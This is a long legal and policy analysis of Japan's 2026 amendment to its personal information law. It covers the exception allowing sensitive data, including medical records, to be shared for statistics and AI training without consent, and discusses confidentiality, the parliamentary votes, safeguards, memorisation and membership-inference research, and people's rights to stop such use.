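Members of the Centrist Reform Alliance asked whether a doctor who shared records under the exception would break this duty. A parliamentary vice-minister at the health ministry answered that using the exception does not automatically excuse a breach. Whether the disclosure is lawful depends on all the circumstances, including whether it was appropriate. According to 渡邉, meeting the amendment's conditions, such as publication, a written agreement and security measures, is one factor in the doctor's favour.

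A hospital must therefore check that the project meets the APPI's conditions, and then judge whether sharing these particular records with this particular company is a justified breach of its patients' confidence. Suppose a start-up wants scans and case notes to train a model that detects pancreatic cancer. Sending scans without names looks fairly easy to defend, because the project may help future patients. Sending the case notes is harder to defend, because they may mention a patient's drinking or a relative's suicide, and such details are harder to remove than a name in a table. The hospital also has to assess the start-up's security, usually without the expertise to do so. If it judges wrongly, its doctors could face a criminal complaint even though the hospital followed every step in the APPI.

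Relying on the duty of confidentiality could, like the old consent rule, deter only the more careful hospitals. Hospitals like Kuroda's may refuse to share, and the records that reach developers may come disproportionately from hospitals that thought about it less. The duty also protects only what people tell members of the professions listed in Article 134, so it does not generally cover the operator of a health app or a company that holds someone's criminal record.

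The bar federation wants a body other than the hospital to notify each patient individually, and a neutral panel that includes lawyers and patients' representatives to review the uses of the data. It argues that putting hospitals in charge of asking patients would burden the hospitals, and that patients find it hard to refuse the people treating them.

### How the parties voted

The bill passed with votes from the governing Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) and Japan Innovation Party and from two opposition parties. In the lower house, most of the resistance on consent came from the Centrist Reform Alliance, which lower-house members of the Constitutional Democratic Party and Komeito had formed in January. Those two parties still sat separately in the upper house.

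| Vote | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| House of Representatives committee, 21 May | LDP, Japan Innovation Party, Democratic Party for the People, Team Mirai | Centrist Reform Alliance, Sanseito |
| House of Councillors committee, 8 July | LDP, Japan Innovation Party, Democratic Party for the People, Team Mirai | Constitutional Democratic Party, Komeito, Communist Party, Sanseito, Okinawa no Kaze |
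| Full House of Councillors, 10 July | LDP, Japan Innovation Party, Democratic Party for the People, Team Mirai and others | Constitutional Democratic Party, Komeito, Communist Party and Sanseito among others |

The lower-house positions come from 渡邉, and the upper-house votes from しんぶん赤旗, including its report of the final vote, *個人情報侵害に道* (2026).

Sanseito, a nationalist party, opposed the privacy bill mainly over digital sovereignty and economic security, not consent. The Centrist Reform Alliance also opposed it, but voted for the companion bill on public-sector data and co-sponsored the lower house's supplementary resolution with the parties that supported the privacy bill. Not all supporters were content with the text either. An LDP member proposed guidelines for medicine and other sectors, and steps to clean the data before and after sharing.

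Opponents blamed business influence. FACTA reported that on 27 May Akira Nagatsuma of the Centrist Reform Alliance accused Matsumoto of doing whatever businesses told him. Daimon made a similar charge about the fines and the lack of a right for consumer groups to sue. The charge is more persuasive on those two points than on the exception itself, because Keidanren failed to win some of the looser terms it had asked for there.

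Critics came closest to a legal remedy on 8 July. The Constitutional Democratic Party, Komeito and Okinawa no Kaze proposed removing sensitive information from the exception altogether. The committee voted this down, passed the government's text and then adopted a supplementary resolution that seven parliamentary groups had proposed together. In May the House of Representatives committee had asked only for adequate security and proper supervision of contractors when businesses use sensitive information for statistics. The July resolution, which 渡邉's *令和８年改正個人情報保護法の成立のご報告* (2026) reprints in full, asks for considerably more:

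- The Commission should make the handling of sensitive information for statistics a priority for supervision.
- The government should revise the guidelines for medicine and clarify how sharing medical histories fits with doctors' confidentiality and with the ethical guidelines for medical research.
- Where other laws have their own rules, the government should respect them and make sure businesses know about them.

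渡邉 sees this as moving a safeguard that the Diet left out of the Act into a resolution and the rules that will follow. This protects patients less than the defeated amendment would have, because the resolution is not binding. The guidelines could still help hospitals a great deal, for example by describing kinds of projects and records for which sharing would normally be justified. They cannot settle the matter completely, because a court hearing a case under Article 134 would decide for itself whether the doctor had good reason to disclose.

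## Conditions on using personal data without consent

A clinic that decides its doctors may lawfully disclose patient records must still meet the APPI's own conditions. Lawyers disagree about how burdensome those conditions are. When the bill went to the Diet, Tanaka and Wachi's *Navigating Japan's proposed APPI amendments* listed the exception under "deregulation". 渡邉 rejects that description because the exception comes with duties.

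Articles 2(13), 30-2 and 31-3 set the main conditions. Commission rules will define the low-risk activities and the standards for foreign recipients. The secretariat's October paper leaves it to guidelines, which are not binding in the way rules are, to set the test of whether a company needs the data. In *AI developers in Japan face web disclosures to train on data*, Rijo (2026) reported that the secretariat put each proposal to the Commission as a question and gave no date for the rules to take effect. The right-hand column below may therefore change.

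| Condition | In the Act | In the October paper |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of work | Finds trends or properties in a large body of information; the result is not about an individual | A model or statistics with no link to particular people, made under four safeguards |
| Need | The user must need the data for that work | No sharing of high-risk data that the work does not need, unless deletion is technically difficult |
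| Agreement | In writing or electronic form, stating that the transfer relies on the exception | "Desirable" to record the planned results, the data items and the safeguards |
| Later use | Only the published work, and no passing on | Systems to prevent both kinds of breach |
| Security | Security measures; supervision of staff and contractors | Prevention of reconstruction; deletion of data no longer needed |
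| Transfers abroad | The recipient must have a system that meets the Commission's standards | Rules will define the standards |

A hypothetical case shows how these conditions work together. A supermarket chain with loyalty cards and a chain of clinics want to know how shopping habits relate to diabetes. They plan to give their records to an AI developer that will model the relationship.

### Contractor or third party

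If the clinics only wanted an analysis of their own records, they could hire the developer as a contractor and would not need consent or publication. 渡邉 advises companies to check first whether this is enough. It is not enough for this project, which would mix data from several clinics. In his reading, a contractor that does this goes beyond the work each client gave it. That would breach the new Article 30-3, so the project needs the exception.

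The choice also changes who supervises the developer. A clinic must supervise its contractors under Article 25, but it has no such duty towards a company that receives data under the exception. That company has direct legal duties instead. 渡邉 calls this a shifting of burdens. Whether the patient gains or loses by it depends on how well the Commission can supervise the company.

The supermarket also has browsing records from its app, linked to devices rather than names. Ordinarily, if it expected the developer to link those records to known people, it would have to confirm that those people had consented. Article 31-3 removes this requirement on much the same conditions as for named records. Once the developer holds the browsing records as personal data, the limits on use and onward sharing apply to them too. 渡邉 sees this as closing a loophole, since companies could otherwise share data freely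 by keeping it in a form that doesn't quite count as personal data.

### What counts as statistics

Article 2(13) covers the method as well as the result, and requires a company to extract elements from a large amount of information and classify, compare or otherwise analyse them. 渡邉 gives a study of buying trends among 100,000 people as an example that uses enough information, and an assessment of one person's creditworthiness as one that does not.

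The government ruled out scoring, advertising and sales uses. In an April commentary on the bill, 渡邉 and colleagues also excluded from the definition any analysis meant to re-identify people or reconnect results to them.

Whether AI development qualifies depends on the stage, according to a May newsletter on generative AI by 渡邉 and colleagues. Pre-training, in which a language model learns general patterns from huge amounts of text, probably qualifies. Fine-tuning, a later round of training on narrower data, may qualify if it adds general knowledge of a field such as medicine, but probably not if it adapts the model to one person's tastes or history. Training on human feedback may qualify if it uses ratings of general quality, but may not if it uses a record of a particular user's preferences. Personal data that a user types into a finished system, or that the system looks up while answering,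 needs a different legal basis.

No authority approves this sorting in advance. The developer examines its own process and decides which stages qualify.

In the hypothetical case, a table showing how diabetes rates vary with purchases of sweet drinks, by age and region, would easily qualify for the exception, but a risk score for each loyalty-card holder would not. A model that takes in a shopping history and returns a risk of diabetes is harder to classify. It might contain only general patterns, which fits the October paper's description of a model with no link to particular people, but its natural use is to tell someone about a particular shopper. 渡邉 thinks that AI which estimates a person's health risk and shows it to them needs careful examination. The companies could argue that the exception covers building the model and that they will ask for consent before using it on anyone. The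 text of the Act leaves room for that argument, but it would be risky to spend much money relying on it before the rules are final.

A more basic difficulty is that the developer can't connect shopping with diabetes without working out which shopper is which patient. The Act's definition restricts the result, so the text seems to permit matching people along the way. But 渡邉 lists linking one person's records across several services among the operations that remain hard to allow even under the exception. He also lists matching people against the recipient's own database, and producing results so finely divided that readers could guess who is in them, such as the only diabetic over 90 in a village.

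If the guidelines adopt his view of linking, ten hospitals could still pool similar records without consent, but joining shopping records to medical ones might require it. The Commission justified the exception by citing demand for analysis across several companies' data, so it needs to settle whether the exception covers this kind of linking.

### The need for the data, and the dispute over names

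The collection and sharing routes both cover only data the user needs for the statistical work. For shared data, that work must also be the recipient's only purpose. If a developer also plans to use a supermarket's records to improve its own shopping recommendations, the exception does not apply at all.

The October paper applies the need test to shared data by combining three conditions. A company may not hand over data that carries a high risk of harm, is unnecessary for the statistical work, and could be deleted without technical difficulty. Suppose the clinics' database has a column recording HIV status, which the diabetes project does not need. The column meets all three conditions, so the clinics must remove it. If the same diagnosis appears in thousands of scanned letters, they may be able to argue that removing it is too difficult. A shopper's shoe size is also irrelevant to the project,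 but it carries little risk, so on this reading the supermarket could leave it in.

The test in the secretariat's diagram is weaker than the rule the medical societies had asked for, under which companies would share only the minimum. It also seems weaker than the wording of the Act, since an irrelevant diagnosis is not "needed" merely because it is hard to remove. The guidelines could be stricter than the diagram.

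The main dispute was over names and addresses. Members of the Centrist Reform Alliance repeatedly asked for hospitals to remove both before sharing medical histories, and wanted pseudonymisation (removing direct identifiers) to be the normal rule for medical data. The government refused to require this in every case and relied on the need test to exclude names that are plainly unnecessary and easy to delete.

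According to 渡邉, guidelines will explain how providers should apply the test, and the government promised a Commission rule requiring recipients to take measures to delete unneeded items as the work proceeds.

The two sides therefore agree about a neat table with a column of names, but disagree about records from which names are hard to remove. The critics' rule would bar a clinic from sending its doctors' notes if it could not remove the names, while the government's rule allows it. Removing them is a real burden, since a small clinic can't read through twenty years of letters. But free text is also where doctors record the family quarrels and suspicions that patients would least like a stranger to read, so the government's limit is weakest for the most revealing records.

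Difficulty may not remain a reason to leave names in the data, however. Members and witnesses in the Diet discussed AI that detects and masks personal details, and as such tools improve, fewer names will be hard to remove. If the Commission keeps its guidelines up to date, the same legal test could then require the removal of many more personal details without any change to the Act.

In the hypothetical case, the developer could match shoppers with patients without receiving their names and birth dates. The supermarket and the clinics could each turn those details into a code by the same method and send only the code. Because the names would then be unnecessary and easy to delete from a table, sending them would probably be unlawful. Each code would still single out one person, so the records would need protection, but the developer's staff would not see whose they were.

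The clinics have to make this judgement before the transfer, and they depend on the developer to explain what data its model needs. The developer has an incentive to ask for more than that, and a clinic manager may not know enough about machine learning to object.

### The 2023 warning to OpenAI

The developer might also want to collect public blogs by people with diabetes. This would fall under Article 30-2(1), which covers sensitive information that is already public. Even identical text would not qualify if it were bought from a closed database.

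The Commission's June 2023 warning to OpenAI dealt with this kind of collection before the exception existed. According to 渡邉 and colleagues, the Commission told OpenAI to avoid, reduce and delete sensitive information, and to stop collecting from a particular site or third party if the person concerned or the Commission asked, unless it had a legitimate reason to refuse. A similar limit applied to sensitive information in prompts from users who had opted out of training. OpenAI also had to explain its purposes in Japanese.

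渡邉 thinks the amendment resembles the Commission's earlier requests to OpenAI, because the government again wants companies to delete or disguise sensitive information before training. The comparison is fair for deletion before training. It fits less well for collection, since the Commission asked OpenAI to try not to collect information that the new Act allows developers to collect. Under the exception, a developer that ignores the Commission's requests also no longer breaches a consent requirement by doing so.

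渡邉 and colleagues reconcile the two through the need test. In their view, the exception does not entitle developers to seek out sensitive information. A developer should filter out what it can and rely on the exception for what it can't avoid. They expect the warning, including the duty to respect requests from websites, to remain useful guidance.

This reading is sensible for a general language model but fits poorly with the word "need", because such a model rarely needs a stranger's diagnosis, only the mass of text in which it happens to appear. The diabetes developer can easily show why it needs patients' accounts of their illness, but it is deliberately looking for them. The guidelines will have to settle whether purposeful collection for a narrow study is better or worse than accidental collection for a broad one. Until then, each developer has to decide how much filtering is enough.

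### What the agreement must contain

Before any records are transferred, the companies must publish what they are doing and agree in writing. The Act requires the agreement only to make clear that the transfer relies on the exception, which could be done in a single sentence.

The October paper describes a fuller agreement, in which the parties check and record what statistics or model they plan to make, which data items they need, and what safeguards the recipient has. But the secretariat calls this "desirable", which suggests that a company could leave it out and still meet the conditions.

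The threat of a fine gives providers a stronger reason to check on recipients. In the House of Councillors, a member asked about a case in which a recipient promised to stay within the exception, signed an agreement with the provider, and then built profiles of individuals. The government answered that a provider that had taken due care would probably not be fined, but that simply believing the recipient would not count as due care.

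渡邉 advises providers to get a written statement of the recipient's purpose, data needs and systems, and to record how they assessed it. He also recommends audit rights, a right to end the contract after a violation, and regular checks that the recipient's work still matches what the parties published. Large companies with legal departments will probably do most of this. The clinics in the hypothetical case may well sign the developer's standard form, and nobody has to see that form before the transfer.

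### Limits on use and onward sharing

The normal rules let a business change its purpose for using personal data to one reasonably related to the old one. Under the exception, the recipient may use the data only for the work that it and the provider have published, apart from cases such as a legal obligation. 渡邉 and colleagues note that AI companies often reuse training data to test later models, demonstrate products to customers or improve advertising. Doing so with data collected under the exception could breach the Act, even if the company never shared the data with anyone else.

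Articles 30-2(7) and (8) allow changes to the published description, normally on condition that both provider and recipient publish them beforehand. In the hypothetical case, the developer could apparently move from diabetes to depression if the clinics cooperated and the new work also met the definition and the need test. The patients would have no say. The rule would still limit the developer to statistical work, but keeping it to a particular subject would depend on the clinics.

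渡邉 and colleagues raise a related problem. A developer that trains a new version of a model on the same records must decide whether this is still the work it announced. They think a substantial change of function or market would probably require a new announcement or another legal basis. Here too the developer judges first, and it benefits from finding no substantial change.

A company that receives records under the exception may not share them again under the same exception, and may give them to third parties only in the few other cases the Act allows. For example, a developer that scrapes publicly available sensitive information can share it once under the exception, but the company that receives it can't use the exception to pass it on. The recipient may use contractors but must supervise them.

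The ban also covers copies and processed versions that still concern living individuals. The developer could not give the joined file to the supermarket, because the supermarket would then learn its customers' diagnoses, but it could hand over the finished table. Whether the developer could sell the trained model freely depends on how much personal data remains in it, and 渡邉 and colleagues warn against assuming that a model is always exempt.

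### Security, reconstruction and deletion

The October paper lists four safeguards: security that prevents reconstruction, deletion of unneeded data, measures against use for other purposes, and measures against unlawful sharing. The secretariat presents them as part of the definition of "creation of statistics, etc." 渡邉 notes that a company that does not meet the exception's requirements loses its benefit, so sharing without consent can breach Article 27(1). If the final rules keep the safeguards in the definition, a developer with no system for deleting data might never have qualified, and the clinics' transfer to it might have been unlawful from the start. If the rules treat the safeguards as separate duties, the same failure would be an ordinary security violation. Keeping them in the definition would give providers much more reason to inspect recipients, but it would also expose a careful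 clinic to the developer's mistakes.

The government told the Diet that improperly restoring personal information from the resulting statistics would count as acquiring it by improper means, which the Act already prohibits. It is harder for outsiders to check whether a developer has deleted the records. The developer is best placed to know when it has finished with them, but it also benefits from keeping them in case a later model can use them.

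Companies can reduce several of these risks with what engineers call privacy-enhancing technologies. Diet members and witnesses discussed four main kinds:

- Differential privacy adds deliberate noise to the data, so that analysts can see the overall pattern but can't tell what is true of one person.
- Secure computation performs the analysis on encrypted data and reveals only the result.
- Federated learning leaves the data with each organisation and sends the model round to learn from it.
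- Synthetic data consists of invented records with the same statistical properties as the real ones.

Federated learning would suit clinics that each hold the same kind of record. It suits the diabetes project less well, because the supermarket holds half of the data needed on each person. Secure computation looks more promising there, since it could match the two halves without showing either to the developer's staff. Differential privacy could then protect the people in very small groups, but would make the results somewhat less accurate.

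The Act does not require companies to delete, pseudonymise or otherwise disguise sensitive information before they share it or train on it, but according to 渡邉, the government repeatedly indicated that rules and guidelines would steer them towards doing so. The government praised Japan's technical level in this field and said the Commission would study how well the techniques work and how to encourage companies to adopt them. The House of Representatives committee asked the government to consider suitable incentives. 渡邉 advises companies to plan on the assumption that they will not be using raw data.

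That advice is prudent, but for now it is only an expectation, which the need test could turn into a duty. A developer that could get the same model from encrypted records arguably does not need readable ones, and the guidelines could adopt that reasoning for medical data. Smaller developers would bear the cost, and the government has been reluctant to impose burdens of this kind across every sector.

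### Sending the data abroad

If the AI developer is based outside Japan, it must have a system that meets the Commission's standards for protecting the records as Japanese law would before it may receive them. The clinics and the supermarket must make sure that this protection continues and publish information about it. In return, they are exempt from Article 28(3), under which a person can normally ask a company for details of how a foreign recipient protects their data. Replacing individual requests with publication makes some sense, since nobody has told the patients that their records were shared.

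The government says the exception does not relax the rules on foreign transfers. The standard a foreign company must meet is unchanged, but sharing data with a company that meets it previously also required consent, and under the exception it does not.

Members also asked about AI training on overseas cloud services. According to 渡邉, the government answered that if a foreign state might gain access to the data, companies must either inform the people concerned and obtain their consent, or manage the risk through contracts and supervision. The clinics would therefore have to assess the other country's surveillance law and decide whether a contract with the developer could address the risk, which few could do without a lawyer in that country.

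## Whether a trained AI model can still reveal personal data

The developer's freedom to sell or publish its finished model in the diabetes project depends on whether the model still contains any patient's details. If it does, the ban on passing on records achieves little, because the details are passed on with the model.

### The clash in the Diet

Expert witnesses raised this problem at hearings in both houses, on 14 May and 19 June. According to 渡邉, witnesses who wanted stronger protection said that training a foundation model (a large general model that developers adapt to many tasks) is not anonymisation, so personal information used in training does not automatically stop being personal information. Outsiders might still recover data from the model or work out whose records went into it. The day after the first hearing, Sakamaki (2026) reported in *Japanese lawmakers clash over AI-related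 privacy risks in data-protection bill* that opposition members thought the looser rules could undermine privacy, while ruling-party members argued that they would speed up data-driven business.

The government answered that the risk is extremely low, because the results must be more general than anonymised data. Unlike a statistic, anonymised data can still contain a separate row for each person.

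The witnesses described what training does to data, while the government described what the law requires of the result. A model that reveals a patient's record would fail the legal definition, so models that meet it carry little risk almost by definition. The government's answer leaves open how many real models would meet the definition and how anyone would find out.

### How personal data can come out of a model

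A language model learns by repeatedly predicting the next word in a text while training software adjusts millions or billions of numbers called weights. The weights mostly capture general patterns, such as grammar or the usual symptoms of diabetes. But when a passage appears many times in the training data, or is so unusual that no general pattern predicts it, the weights can encode the passage itself, which researchers call memorisation. The right prompt may then bring back a passage about a patient, even though nobody could open the model and find a file with the patient's name on it.

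Extraction means recovering text a model has memorised. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini and colleagues (2021) recovered hundreds of word-for-word passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Some contained names, phone numbers and email addresses, and passages could be recovered even if they appeared in only one document. The harm was limited because OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on public web pages, but the same result from a model trained on clinic letters would be far more serious.

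Membership inference means determining whether a particular person's record was in the training data. If everyone in the data has diabetes, learning that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis. Shokri and colleagues introduced the method in 2017. As *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) explains, they trained imitation models with and without a given record and compared the two groups' behavior. A model often responds slightly more confidently to examples it was trained on.

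A model can infer sensitive traits about people without having memorised their data. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab and colleagues (2024) gave language models real people's Reddit comments and asked them to guess traits such as location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. The models used general knowledge to interpret clues in the comments, so removing all data about those people from the training data would not have prevented the inferences.

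### Evidence on membership inference

Until recently, researchers could not tell whether membership inference failed on large language models because the models were safe or because the attacks were weak. Strong attacks require training many reference models, which is very expensive. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models, with between 10 million and 1 billion weights, on up to 50 million examples each from C4, a public collection of web text. They then ran one of the strongest known attacks.

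They scored the attack by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random training example above a random example the model was not trained on. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. When the team trained models in the usual way, with one pass through a dataset matched to the model's size, the attack beat guessing but never reached 0.7. It did best against a model with 85 million weights (0.699) and worst against one with 489 million (0.547). Scores showed no steady trend with model size, and the attack scored 0.553 against the largest model.

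These results support the government's position for models that learn from huge amounts of text in a single pass. An attack this weak seldom lets an outsider be confident whether a particular person's data was in the training set. For example, if the training set included 1,000 of a hypothetical city's 100,000 residents, an attack that caught 5% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag 50 people correctly and 990 wrongly.

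The diabetes developer has more reason for concern, because it has far less data and may train on it several times. Hayes and colleagues tested the effect of repetition on a model with 44 million weights. The attack scored 0.620 after one pass through the full dataset and 0.744 after two passes through half of it, which is the same total amount of training. A hospital model trained ten times on data from the same few thousand patients could well be more exposed than a general chatbot, even though the chatbot is much larger and attracts more public concern.

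The average score can also hide people whose data is easy to detect. Examples used late in training tended to be more at risk, though text length also mattered. The study found no correlation between how easily an attacker could detect that an example was in the training data and how easily they could extract it. A developer whose model passes one kind of test therefore cannot assume it would pass the other.

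The study also gives reason to be wary of attacks that save computation by not training reference models. These often do little better than guessing, so their failure is poor evidence that a model is safe. Earlier studies made the opposite mistake of treating unreliable successes as evidence of leakage. Several reported scores of about 0.8 after comparing text from before a model's training cut-off with text from after it. Hayes and colleagues explain that the newer text differed in other ways, so the attacks may only have been telling old text from new.

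Some researchers now try to detect whether a model was trained on a whole dataset, rather than on a single record, by combining weak signals from many records. This threatens patients less than a test that singles them out, and it might help a hospital show that a company trained a model on its records without permission.

### What the protective techniques achieve and cost

The government's answer to the witnesses relied partly on privacy-enhancing technologies. 渡邉 reports advice to combine them at every stage by removing identifiers before sharing, protecting the data during training, filtering the model's output, and testing for re-identification afterwards. Secure computation and federated learning keep raw records away from the developer's staff, but even together they don't stop the model from memorising those records and reproducing, for example, a patient's letter.

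Differential privacy deals with the finished model directly. During training, the software limits how far any one example can change the weights and adds random noise to hide what influence remains. The formal guarantee compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ by a single record. For any set of possible results S, a training method M must satisfy:

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

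Here ε (epsilon) measures how much one record may change the odds, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for failure. Both should be small. The guarantee also limits membership inference. If an attacker accepts wrongly flagging 1% of people not in the data, then ignoring δ, the attack can correctly identify at most 2.7% of the people in the data when ε is 1, and 7.4% when ε is 2. When ε is 8, the formula gives a number above 100%, so it sets no useful limit. A company's claim that it uses differential privacy therefore means little unless it also states ε.

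Google's *VaultGemma* (2025) shows that a strong privacy guarantee can make a model less useful. Google trained this language model, which has one billion weights, with ε of at most 2. When its researchers prompted the model with the openings of training passages, they found no detectable memorisation, but they judged it about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. The guarantee applies to each stretch of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) rather than to each person, so a patient whose illness is described in twenty years of letters appears in many stretches and gets much weaker protection. For medical data, the guarantee should cover everything about one patient.

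A cheaper safeguard is to filter the data before training, using software that finds and masks names, addresses and record numbers. The software will miss some, such as misspelt surnames, and it can't easily detect when other details identify someone, such as a fisherman who lost an arm in a particular storm. Stricter masking removes useful information, since a model trained without dates can't learn how quickly a disease progresses.

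A developer can also filter the model's answers, but the memorised data stays in the model. The filter works only while the developer controls access, because anyone who receives the weights can run the model without it. The Japan Association of New Economy's request to allow models that merely withhold personal information is therefore easier to defend for an online service than for a model that other companies can download.

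Unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular data after training. The reliable way is to retrain the model from the beginning without the data, which for a large model can take as much computing as the original training. Methods that need less computing adjust the existing weights until the model stops producing the unwanted material. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that after unlearning with methods designed to keep the model useful, models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. The figure rose to 83% when the models were compressed by storing each weight less precisely, a routine way to save memory. The adjustments had been so small that rounding undid many of them. Unlearning of this kind may be worth doing after a mistake is discovered, but it does not justify including unnecessary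 diagnoses in the training data.

### Tables, classifiers and language models

The exception applies the same definition to very different products. 渡邉 and colleagues note that the bill does not single out generative AI for regulation, but the diabetes project could produce a table, a small model or a chatbot, and each would need different checks.

A table of diabetes rates can be read in full, and the risk of revealing personal data comes mostly from small groups and repeated publication. If a village had 12 diabetic patients in March and 13 in April, a neighbour who knows that only one family moved in can guess that someone in that family has diabetes. Standard remedies include merging small groups and rounding the counts.

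A small classifier that estimates diabetes risk from a shopping history may be nearly as safe. A simple formula with forty weights, fitted to 50,000 shoppers, has little room to store anything about any one of them. But some classifiers keep the training records and compare each new shopper with the most similar ones, so a developer that sold such a model would be handing over the records themselves. The Commission would therefore need to know how a classifier works, because it cannot judge one by its size or by the name "AI model".

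A language model fine-tuned on the clinics' letters is the hardest case because it can store long passages, and nobody can test every prompt that might reproduce one. Fine-tuning also usually uses a narrow dataset and often makes several passes through it, both of which make memorisation more likely.

The Diet came to recognise this difference while considering the bill. According to the Commission's October paper, the House of Representatives committee asked in May for measures to stop anyone identifying a person by checking the results against other information, which is the familiar risk with a table. In July, the House of Councillors committee widened this request to cover other methods and added its warning about models that identify people or infer their sensitive information. That warning makes it harder for the Commission to treat every trained model like a table.

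### What a Commission rule would need to test

The four safeguards in the October paper mainly govern how a company handles its data. One of them, preventing the reconstruction of original data, could also apply to the finished model, but it includes no way to measure whether the developer has succeeded.

A workable rule would compare what someone can learn about a patient from a model trained with that patient's record and from one trained without it. If both models infer diabetes from the same shopping basket, the patient's record did not cause the inference. The inference may still harm the patient, but barring every model that can infer a sensitive trait would exclude most capable language models, including ones never trained on a Japanese medical record. The Act would instead have to address the harm when a company uses the model, through its ban on improper use and the need for a lawful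 basis for handling the shopper's data.

The rule would also need to require tests for both extraction and membership inference, strong enough that passing them is meaningful evidence of privacy protection. Few developers could train 128 reference models for each product, as Hayes and colleagues did for their main experiments. Developers could instead add records of invented patients to the training data and check whether the model later reveals them, which takes less computation. The Commission could also accept differential privacy in place of some tests, if the developer states ε and applies the guarantee to all of a patient's data together. In either case, the pass mark should be based on the people most at risk, such as those with rare diseases, because an average would hide their higher risk.

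Developers should test the model in the form that others will receive. If customers get the weights, the developer should test without the output filter, and if it plans to compress the model, it should test the compressed version. The Commission has to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable, because no experiment can determine that. It could reasonably demand more for psychiatric notes than for purchases of sweet drinks. It could put the duty to test in the binding rules and the thresholds in guidelines, which are easier to update as attacks improve.

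The most awkward problem is timing, because clinics need to know whether the exception applies before they hand over their records, but the model can't be tested until it has been trained. The Commission could set separate conditions for the transfer and the model's release. The transfer would qualify if the developer had already committed to suitable training methods and tests, and the developer could release the model only after it passed those tests. A model that failed would stay under the same restrictions as the records until the developer fixed or deleted it. If the transfer's legality depended on the final test result, a careful clinic could discover a year later that it had shared its patients' records unlawfully.

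## What people can find out about the use of their data, and what they can stop

The clinics might ask a developer how its model did in such tests. Their patients are less likely to ask, because nobody has to tell them individually that the project exists. A request for consent would have told them who wanted their data and why, and let them refuse. Under the statistics exception, they have to rely on a public notice for that information, and they can object only by requesting suspension under Article 35.

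### What companies must publish

A developer that collects sensitive information already on the web must first publish its name and a description of the statistical or AI work. When one business shares data with another, both must publish the parties' names and the description before the transfer, and the recipient must keep its notice up afterwards. Commission rules will add further items.

The rules will also settle how companies publish notices, which may matter as much as what they publish, because a company could otherwise put the notice deep in a privacy policy that hardly anyone reads. The October paper calls for a transparent method that makes notices easy to search for. Rijo (2026), in *AI developers in Japan face web disclosures to train on data without consent*, reported that each sharing arrangement would get its own page, which would name both parties and be readable by search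 engines. The final rule may require less, but with such pages a patient could find a clinic's arrangements by searching for the clinic's name. Journalists and patient groups could do the same for hundreds of clinics, and they would probably read more of these pages than patients would.

The House of Representatives committee also asked the Commission to keep track of the notices and publish the necessary information itself. The House of Councillors committee expressly mentioned foreign companies in its request for monitoring, which 渡邉 reprints.

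A single list on the Commission's website would be the obvious way to do this. The Commission already publishes such a list for businesses that use the opt-out procedure, but those businesses have to notify it. Under the exception, a company only has to publish a notice, so the Commission would have to find the notices itself, which is feasible if search engines can read them. Finding companies that unlawfully share data without a notice is much harder, because from outside they look the same as companies that share no data.

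### Whether a notice tells people about their own records

Even a complete notice describes a project without naming the people whose data it uses. In the diabetes project, the published pages would name the clinics, the supermarket and the developer. A patient treated for diabetes at the clinics for ten years could guess that the developer has their records, but someone who had a single blood test there in 2011 could guess this only if the pages also gave the period and the kinds of record.

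The rules could require both details without exposing anybody, and the details would matter because a short label can cover many kinds of information. On 12 May the government told the House of Representatives committee that it would set no advance limit on the range of personal information a recipient could receive. 渡邉 gives the example of raw epidemiological data containing names, device identifiers, map coordinates, times and medical histories. "Epidemiological data" would be an accurate label for this in a notice, but few patients would realise that the data included where they had been and when.

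The provider's records may be more useful than the notice. Since the 2020 amendment took effect, people have been able to ask a business for its records of transfers to third parties (Article 33(5)). 渡邉 lists the duty to keep these records among the rules that still apply, at least in part, under the exception. A patient who saw a clinic's notice might therefore be able to ask the clinic whether it had sent their file. This would give the patient information closer to what a consent form provides, but only if they found the notice and knew of the right.

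People will learn much less from notices about web scraping. A developer can publish its name and say that it is building a language model, but it can't list the millions of people mentioned in the text it collects. If someone's friend has blogged about that person's depression, the person has no reason to look up the developer, and its notice would not mention them. Listing the main websites scraped would help a little, but mostly the people who run them.

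People also can't see what happens to their records after a transfer. The government told the Diet that even a quick look at a record for another purpose breaks the law, but a patient would almost never learn that an employee had looked at their record out of curiosity.

### The grounds for stopping a use

An adult who wants a company to stop using their data or delete it can make a suspension request under Article 35, but normally needs one of the grounds below. The Commission's diagrams list Article 35 among the rules that apply to providers, recipients and developers that scrape the web, so people keep these rights under the exception, although it makes several of the grounds much less useful.

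| Ground | Use against a company relying on the exception |
|---|---|
| The business used the data beyond its purpose, used it improperly or acquired it unlawfully (Article 35(1)) | Available if the company broke the rules, for example by scoring customers |
| The business shared the data unlawfully (Article 35(3)) | Available if the transfer did not meet the exception's conditions |
| The business no longer needs the data (Article 35(5)) | Available once the work is finished, though the company is the first to judge when that is |
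| A leak occurred that the business must report to the Commission (Article 35(5)) | Available if the person hears about the leak |
| The handling may harm the person's rights or legitimate interests (Article 35(5)) | Possible, but the person has to show why |

The first two grounds used to follow from the consent rules. If a developer scraped someone's diagnosis without consent and no other exception applied, the collection was unlawful and the person could demand deletion. If a hospital shared the diagnosis without consent, the patient could demand that it stop. Once the exception makes the same collection and sharing lawful, people can no longer refuse beforehand or object afterwards that they didn't consent, which was their easiest argument. Both demands then fail unless the company has broken some other rule. This result required no change to Article 35.

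The last ground in the table is the most open-ended. The 2020 amendment added it, along with the two above it, because the older grounds helped only people who could point to certain violations. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a company that keeps sending direct mail after the recipient has asked it to stop. A company relying on the statistics exception could answer that the Commission itself regards the work as posing little risk. That answer would probably be enough for most patients, who only dislike the idea of their records being shared, but it would be weaker against someone hiding from a violent former partner if the shared records included a current address.

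Article 35 also leaves out some of the data that the exception covers, because it applies only to retained personal data. A large collection of scraped web pages may not qualify if nobody has made it searchable by person. Browsing records linked only to a device do not qualify, because they are personal-related information, which suspension requests do not cover. In the diabetes project, a shopper could not use Article 35 to stop the supermarket from sending such records, although the right could apply once the developer had linked them to a known person.

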